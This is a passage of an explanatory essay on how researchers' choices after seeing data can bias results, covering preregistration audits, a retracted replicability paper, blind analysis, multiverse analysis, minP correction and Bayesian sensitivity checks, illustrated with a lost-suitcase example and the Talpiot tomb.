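A detailed plan appears to help, but its benefit may be smaller than the gap between 2.09 and 1.38. Registered trials without a plan did worse than unregistered trials, and it seems unlikely that filling in a registry entry made researchers or journals more selective. The groups probably differed in their researchers and projects. Some authors, for example, may register only because a journal requires it and attach nothing more than they have to. Trials with a plan also did not do significantly better than unregistered trials in the count of borderline results.

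Brodeur and colleagues describe their own study as exploratory. They registered a plan for it but could not prove that they did so before running any analyses, and they later added the comparison of trials with and without a plan.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or it lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two matched their plans, one disclosed all its deviations, and 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. Undisclosed changes affected the exclusion rules in 12 studies and the statistical analysis in 13.

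Claesen and colleagues counted any clear discrepancy, however small, so these numbers do not show that 24 of the 27 results were biased. One team that had planned to test 80 children recruited 81 by mistake, and disclosed it. Another excluded four people who had plainly ignored the instructions, explained that the plan had no rule for this, and reported that including them would not have changed the results. An undisclosed exclusion rule is more worrying, because the researchers may have tried several.

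Later audits suggest that the problem persisted. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), which covers 300 studies, reports that plans often lacked methodological details and that studies often deviated from them without disclosing it. In another audit, of 459 registered studies, more than half of the articles omitted planned hypotheses or added new ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*. Medicine has had registries for longer, but Wiseman and Watt cite research showing that the published primary outcome differs from the registered one in about a third of trials.

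Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, surveyed 519 researchers, who nevertheless considered a significant result more credible if it came from a registered test. Most would let authors deviate from the plan as much as they like, provided they document and explain the changes. This works only if someone compares the paper with the plan, and 70% said they looked at registrations at least some of the time when reviewing papers. These checks can fail even for papers about the benefits of registration.

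### The retraction of a paper about rigour

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of attempts to replicate a set of new findings in social and behavioural science had succeeded, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier projects. Their paper, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings*, concluded that this justified confidence in "rigour-enhancing methods", including large samples and pre-registration. One co-author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a prominent advocate of pre-registration.

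Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project was not originally about replicability. The researchers had planned to study whether merely investigating an effect makes it decline. They had also not registered their analyses of replicability, although their paper claimed they had. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted their paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cites the missing registration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

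Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the paper for the investigation and finding what amounts to a shifting reference class. A replication rate is the share of a set of original findings that replicated. The paper's "original discoveries" were sometimes effects from pilot studies and sometimes from the larger studies that followed. The paper also claimed that the pilots had been registered, but Hullman found registrations for only a handful.

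Critics could establish all this because the project's documents were public. The journal had published the paper even though two reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots. Gelman commented on Hullman's post that many published papers have similar faults, and that this one was held to a higher standard. After the retraction, the 86% can no longer serve as evidence that rigorous methods raise replication rates, though whether they do is still an open question.

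### Objections and replies

Some psychologists object that registration does nothing to improve weak theories. Imai and colleagues list Szollosi and colleagues among those who make this argument. If nobody has any idea what Helen packs, the clerk can still register a guess. Registering it prevents later adjustments but gives no reason to believe it. Defenders reply that registration is a specific tool for a specific problem. Gelman accepts this reply, but fears that reformers have sometimes presented such tools as a way to reach solid science without changing theory or measurement. The objection is a good reason not to treat registration as a mark of quality, but it doesn't justify choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

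Other critics question the assumption that researchers may not use the same data both to form a hypothesis and to test it. Rubin (2025) cites several of them, including Devezer and colleagues, and adds that the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research has no agreed formal definition. Mayo supports registration but agrees that using data twice can be legitimate. When someone dented her car, she looked for a tail fin that matched the dent. She used the dent both to form a hypothesis about which make of car was responsible and to test it. The test was severe because hardly any other make could have left the same mark.

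Mayo's other example is a search of a DNA database for a match to a criminal's profile. If the database holds a million innocent people and one person in a billion would match by chance, the search has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false match. If one in 10,000 would match, it will produce about 100 false matches. Both searches use the data to select the suspect, but the police can tell which search is reliable because they know how many profiles they compared. Nobody knows how many ways of scoring the Talpiot names Feuerverger would have considered reasonable. Registering one fixed rule removes that uncertainty, which justifies registration better than a general ban on using data twice does.

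Mayo also sees a tension between registration and the likelihood principle, under which a hypothesis invented after the fact has the same support as one written down beforehand. Registration is still useful to the clerk's readers, even though the principle seems to give Bayesians little reason to register anything. Readers need to know whether Helen's probabilities came from her or from the contents of the case, and whether the clerk left out any items. A dated plan answers the first question, and the commitment to report all four items lets readers check the second.

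Preregistered plans can turn out to be wrong. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) discusses five situations in which researchers might deviate from a plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of background hypotheses on which the test relies. Lakens argues that researchers should judge each deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A deviation can make the test less severe, but it can also make the test more severe or the conclusion more valid.

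Suppose the clerk had mixed up the strangers' figures for sports kit and office clothes when copying them from the luggage survey. The registered plan would then give a 29% probability that the original four items came from Helen's case. Correcting the error would lower this to 21%. The correction is justified even after the case is open, because the survey determines the right figures and leaves the clerk no choice. Nothing in the survey would justify deciding at that point that toys are irrelevant. For either change, the clerk should report the result with and without it.

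Readers also need to know when a researcher changed the plan. With an ordinary registration, they have to rely on the researcher's account. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* recommends registering in stages, so that the record shows when, why and how a plan changed. A researcher could then show that a decision to remove some participants came before any analysis.

Registration offers the least protection when the data already exist, because it is hard to verify that nobody looked at them first. The data usually do already exist when people assess evidence about a past event. Feuerverger could have registered his rules before calculating anything, but he already knew the names in the tomb.

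## What can be done once the data have been seen?

An analyst can still reduce the bias when the evidence about a crime, an accident or an archaeological find is already public. The analyst can hide part of the evidence from the people who set the rules, ask people who have never heard of the case to set them, run every reasonable analysis instead of one, or correct for the number of analyses tried.

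### Hiding the answer while setting the rules

In a blind analysis, the people who choose the exclusions and the model cannot see how their choices affect the result. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, which Dunnington did not measure accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

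Software can hide the true result from the team by adding a fixed secret number to it, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains. If the true result is 20.3 and the secret number is 4.1, the team sees 24.4. They can tell that a new exclusion rule moves the result by 0.2, but not whether the change brings it closer to the value they expect.

According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, a team whose result disagrees with theory looks for a bug, usually finds one, and stops looking once the result agrees. Even if every correction is right, errors that favour agreement stay in. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. Luis Alvarez noticed how many corrections and decisions about which runs to accept lay behind the claim. He suggested a blind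 analysis, and the group published nothing more on free quarks.

Blinding data that someone has already collected takes two people. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, in *Flexible Yet Fair*, recommend these steps for a study that predicts an outcome from several other variables:

1. A data manager shuffles the outcomes among the participants and leaves everything else intact.
2. The analyst examines the shuffled data and settles the exclusions, transformations and model.
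3. The analyst records the final code.
4. The manager restores the true order, and the analyst runs the code unchanged.

Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, used blinded analysis with data from 916 people. They tested whether people's slowest reactions are the best guide to their mental ability, measured here by a memory test. Vandekerckhove received the memory scores in random order, so when he found an inconsistency in the registered plan, he could repair it without any risk of favouring a result. Once the scores were back in their correct order, the Bayes factors against the idea were 64 for easy trials and 222 for hard ones.

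The plan had another fault that could not be seen in the shuffled scores. It assumed that people with better memories would never react more slowly, but in the real data they seemed to be slightly slower. When Dutilh and colleagues dropped the assumption, the Bayes factors fell to 6.3 and 20, about a tenth of their earlier size. These still count against the idea, but they come from an analysis chosen after the results were known.

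Blinding seems to make plans easier to keep. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* reports on 120 teams that analysed the same data, 61 with a registered plan and 59 with blinding. There was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 71) that blinded teams deviated less from their plans, and both methods took about the same time.

Blind analysis offers less protection against an analyst who wants a particular answer. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) uses theory and simulations to show that self-interested analysts can produce about as much bias when blinded as when not. An analyst who cannot see which patients recovered may still know that the treated patients were younger and that younger patients recover more often. Leaving age out of the model will then make the treatment look more effective than it is. MacCoun and Perlmutter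 (2015), who urged more fields to adopt blind analysis, concede that researchers have little incentive to use a method that makes desirable results harder to get.

The options in a public case depend on whether some of the evidence can still be withheld from the people assessing it. Reviewers of hospital deaths can judge the deaths without seeing the staff rota, and a DNA examiner can interpret the sample before seeing the suspect's profile. Withholding evidence is harder for the Talpiot tomb, because the names are almost all of the evidence and a television documentary has made them famous.

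### Asking people who have not seen the find

Independent elicitation uses the same evidence but has different people make the choices. The organiser recruits people who know the background but not what was found, asks them for the relevant categories and their probabilities, checks that each set of probabilities adds up to 1, and stores the answers before showing any of them the evidence.

Suppose the suitcase clerk asks three of Helen's friends, none of whom has seen the case, what she usually packs. The strangers' figures stay as they were, and the four items are still the harness, the chalk bag, the shirt and the toy:

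| Friend | Climbing gear | Other sports kit | Office clothes | Children's things | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from odds of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.67 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.56 | 14% |

If the clerk trusts the friends equally, the ratios average 2.91 and the posterior is 23%. The column that the clerk fitted to the contents gave 57%, well above any of these.

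The questions can still reveal what was found. For example, someone who had seen the harness may have proposed "climbing gear" as a category. A historian who is asked how likely Mary Magdalene's family was to write her name as Mariamenou can guess what is in the tomb. The organiser can reduce this problem by letting the experts write their own lists, or by asking about several families without saying which one matters. Finding suitable experts is harder, because most people who know first-century Jewish names well have heard of the tomb, and those who haven't may not know enough.

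Keeping analysts from seeing the results doesn't make them agree on a method either. In the red-card project, Silberzahn and Uhlmann had the 29 teams rate one another's methods before anyone saw the results. The teams considered some methods less defensible than others but never agreed on which was best.

An organiser can at least test the experts on cases with known answers. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* gave 17 teams 14 data sets and asked them to infer which features of a task differed between two conditions. The study's organisers had set those features themselves, so they could mark the answers. Historians could similarly assign probabilities to the ownership of tombs whose owners are known from other evidence.

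### Running every combination

"It is good to analyze data in different ways!" Gelman writes in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024). "The mistake is to choose just one." A multiverse analysis follows this advice. The analyst lists the disputed decisions and the defensible options for each, runs every combination and reports all the results. Gelman cites Steegen and colleagues, who applied the idea in 2016 to fertility research much like the red-shirt study. They considered five ways of assessing fertility, three of defining when a period starts and three of classifying relationships, which together with the remaining choices gave 168 combinations.

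A small multiverse analysis of the suitcase can use three decisions. Suppose the records don't show whether Helen's case is in this office, so the clerk can take as the reference class either the 11 cases here or all 101 across the city, including those 11. The clerk can also keep the separate likelihood ratios for the shirt and the toy or treat both items as neutral. Finally, the clerk can count or exclude the chalk bag, because it was in an outside pocket, where staff sometimes put loose things they have picked up. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that strangers' luggage has the same mix of contents everywhere.

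| Shirt and toy | Chalk bag | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, 11 cases | Posterior, 101 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ratios | Counted | 2.67 | 21% | 2.6% |
| Own ratios | Excluded | 0.67 | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Neutral | Counted | 16 | 62% | 14% |
| Neutral | Excluded | 4 | 29% | 3.8% |

The reference class changes the odds by a factor of 10, the "other" rule by 6 and the exclusion rule by 4. Together they change the odds by a factor of 240, which moves the probability from 0.7% to 62%. The clerk can also use these factors to decide what to investigate. An hour finding out where Helen's case was logged would be more useful than an hour on the chalk bag.

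A specification curve shows the same results in a graph. The analyst sorts them from lowest to highest, plots each as a dot, and marks below each dot the options that produced it. If all the high dots share one option, readers can see at once that the conclusion depends on that option.

Half of this grid should not be there, because the neutral rule fails the test that every likelihood ratio must pass. Without the neutral rule, the posteriors range from 0.7% to 21%, or to 23% if the clerk pools office clothes and children's things as a second "other" rule.

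Six of the eight original results are below 25%, but that proportion depends on which rows the clerk thought to include, and adding two near-copies of the third row would change it. It therefore does not show that the case is probably not Helen's. For this reason, *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) does not treat such frequencies as probabilities, and in the simplest case summarises the results by their range. It also requires all the analyses to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones.

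### Correcting the smallest p-value

An analyst who has run many tests and wants to report the best can correct it for the search. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This is too severe when the tests use the same data and mostly agree. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, recommend a correction that allows for the overlap:

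1. Run all the analyses and note the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle the outcomes, so that any real connection disappears.
3. Run all the analyses again on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000.
5. Report the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as low as the original one.

One study linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with p = 0.0034, but the researchers had also tested many other foods. When critics randomly shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one p-value that low turned up about 28% of the time, so the corrected p-value is about 0.28. Correcting for about 96 independent tests would give the same value.

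Mandl and colleagues then applied the method to records of 3,163 brain operations, asking whether oxygen levels during surgery affect later complications. They combined two ways of treating missing values, three ways of coding oxygen levels and several other choices into 48 analyses. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, at least one analysis was significant in 70% of samples of 100 patients and 76% of samples of 3,000, but the minP correction kept the rate at 5%.

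For the suitcase, exact calculation can replace shuffling. The neutral rule gave p = 0.052 and the full likelihood ratio gave p = 0.084. A clerk who calculates both and reports the smaller should account for how often a stranger's case would reach 0.052 or lower on either score, which is 7.2% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would have given 10.5%.

A related test for specification curves checks whether the median effect across all the analyses could be due to chance. Mandl and colleagues object that 99 useless analyses would hide a real effect found by one good analysis. Their own method would probably detect that effect, since it uses only the smallest p-value.

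Shuffling is not always possible. If the analysis adjusts for age, for example, shuffling the outcomes removes their association with age as well as with the treatment. The method also requires repeating every analysis on every shuffled data set, which Bartoš and colleagues consider prohibitive when the analyses come from many separate teams.

The correction covers only the analyses on the list. For the Talpiot tomb, one could draw thousands of random tombs from the lexicon and score each by whichever rule suits it best, as may have happened with the real tomb. But Feuerverger's rule for Mariamenou [η] Mara exists only because that inscription was found. A fair comparison would need the special rules he would have devised for each of the other tombs, and nobody can list those.

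### Posterior odds as a range

Bayesians can show how far a result depends on the prior by recalculating it for a whole range of priors. In a complex model each recalculation may take hours or days. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, replace them with one extra calculation. The analyst first computes the Bayes factor at a reference width τ₀, then fits a larger model in which the width τ is itself unknown and every value in the range is equally plausible beforehand. The data make some widths more plausible than others, and the analyst estimates this posterior density, p(τ | data). The Bayes factor at any other width is then:

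BF(τ) = BF(τ₀) × p(τ | data) / p(τ₀ | data)

In Lovric's example of 50 observations with z = 2, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is 1.21 at a width of 0.8. The posterior density at a width of 1.5 is 0.56 times the density at 0.8, so the Bayes factor at 1.5 is 0.68, which matches a direct calculation.

Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, plot the Bayes factor against the effect size that the alternative hypothesis predicts, because few readers have an opinion about the width of a prior. In their example, 100 observations have a mean one standard error from zero. The data favour the null by less than 3 to 1 over a hypothesis that predicts an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, and by about 150 to 1 over one that predicts 0.5. Readers who expected different effect sizes can each find the relevant Bayes factor on the same curve.

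These curves make it pointless to pick a convenient prior, but they vary only the prior. If the analyst has excluded observations that weaken the preferred conclusion, every point on the curve is wrong.

An analyst who is unsure which model or reference class is right can average over them with stated weights. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 70% chance that Helen's case is in this office and a 30% chance that it could be any of the 101. The prior probability that the case on the counter is hers is 0.7/11 + 0.3/101, or 6.7%. With the full likelihood ratio of 2.67, the posterior is 16%. With weights of 20% and 80%, the posterior would be 6.7%. The clerk should average the priors before updating, because averaging the two posteriors, 21% and 2.6%, ignores that the contents fit one possibility slightly better than the other.

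A clerk who cannot defend any weights can report an interval. Prior odds between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, and a likelihood ratio between 0.67 and 2.67, give posterior odds between 1 to 150 and 1 to 3.75. This interval is too wide to be an estimate, but it may be enough for a decision. If the office hands over a case only when the owner is more likely than not to be right, it would keep this one, because the odds are below even throughout the interval.

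### Who decides which analyses are defensible?

All these methods still require someone to choose the options, the range of priors and the weights, usually after seeing the data. An analyst can therefore make a weak finding look solid by varying only the assumptions that don't affect the result. Feuerverger did thirty-odd recalculations but kept the three decisive assumptions fixed. Readers would have learned more from just eight analyses, covering every combination of two options for each of those assumptions.

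A critic can do the reverse and obscure a sound finding with bad analyses. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg made this complaint about a political science project that ran billions of regressions. Okubo (2026) recounts in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* that Auspurg wrote rules for what makes a model justified and applied them to one of the project's topics. Of 92,160 analyses, 1,152 passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran the project, replied that what counts as justified "is itself heavily contested", and that leaving out a variable can bias a result just as including a bad one can.

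Weighting the analyses by how well they fit the data doesn't solve the problem, because it can come close to choosing a single model. Okubo describes an earlier exchange in which the sociologist Adam Slez proposed such weights and Cristobal Young replied that one model got 94% of the weight in Slez's own example.

A better approach separates interchangeable options from options that answer different questions. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) follows a scheme by Del Giudice and Gangestad in which only arbitrary choices are combined in the same multiverse analysis. Choices that are not equivalent, or may not be, get separate analyses.

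Okubo develops this idea for studies of cause and effect, using the wage premium for union members as an example. If people in certain occupations are both better paid and more likely to join a union, the analyst should adjust for occupation. If joining a union gets people into better-paid occupations, adjusting would remove part of the effect. A multiverse analysis that mixed the two made the premium look fragile, because one estimate in five was negative. When Okubo grouped the analyses by their causal assumptions, the premium was positive and significant under all six sets of assumptions that allowed an estimate. Under a seventh, in which occupation both affects union membership and is affected by it, no choice of variables gave a valid answer.

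Okubo accepts that the result depends on which assumptions are on the list. Grouping replaces a vague dispute about what is defensible with a specific one about occupation, which outside evidence might settle, though it does not make the list independent of the data. For a case like the Talpiot tomb, the most useful safeguard would be to let supporters and opponents each nominate assumptions, subject to checks such as the average ratio of 1, because a conclusion deserves more confidence if it holds under its opponents' assumptions and not only its author's.

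### When fresh data can settle the matter

New evidence is the best remedy for a rule chosen after the fact. If the suitcase contains more than four items, the clerk can keep the column fitted to the first four, take out four more and calculate the likelihood ratio from the new items alone. That column gave other sports kit a probability of zero, so a single tennis racket among the new items would show that it was wrong. New data would not correct the neutral rule, which would be just as wrong about the new items.

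The final calculation must exclude the data that suggested the rule. Particle physicists who use early data to design an analysis have to omit those data from the result to call it fully blind. Researchers with one large data set can split it, search freely in one part and test the analysis they choose once in the other. Splitting reduces statistical power, so a test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full data has only about a 51% chance in half of it.

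Some questions allow no such test. The Talpiot tomb has little left to examine, and the tomb next to it gave only indirect evidence of whose it was. The analyst can still test the method on invented data, as Gelman recommends. One could simulate thousands of tombs, some of them belonging to the family, and check whether about 60% of the tombs given a posterior of 60% are the family's. This would catch an error like the neutral rule, but it would not show whether the simulated families chose names and buried their dead as real ones did. The analyst may therefore still have to report a wide interval for a unique event.

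### A checklist for judging someone else's posterior odds

- What did the analyst know when choosing the categories and probabilities, and does a dated record confirm it?
- Which population do the prior odds come from, and do both halves of each likelihood ratio rest on the same background assumptions?
- Do the probabilities of all possible findings add up to 1 under each hypothesis?
- Which findings have a likelihood ratio of 1, and is there evidence that they are equally probable either way?
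- What could have turned up that would have lowered the odds?
- Does any ratio of zero follow from logic, or should it be a small probability?
- Could one cause explain several findings that the analyst has multiplied together as if they were independent?
- How many searches, tests or scoring rules lie behind the reported figure?
- Do the odds still lead to the same decision when the most disputed assumption changes, and not just the minor settings?
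- Is there any evidence that played no part in setting the rules, and what does it give on its own?
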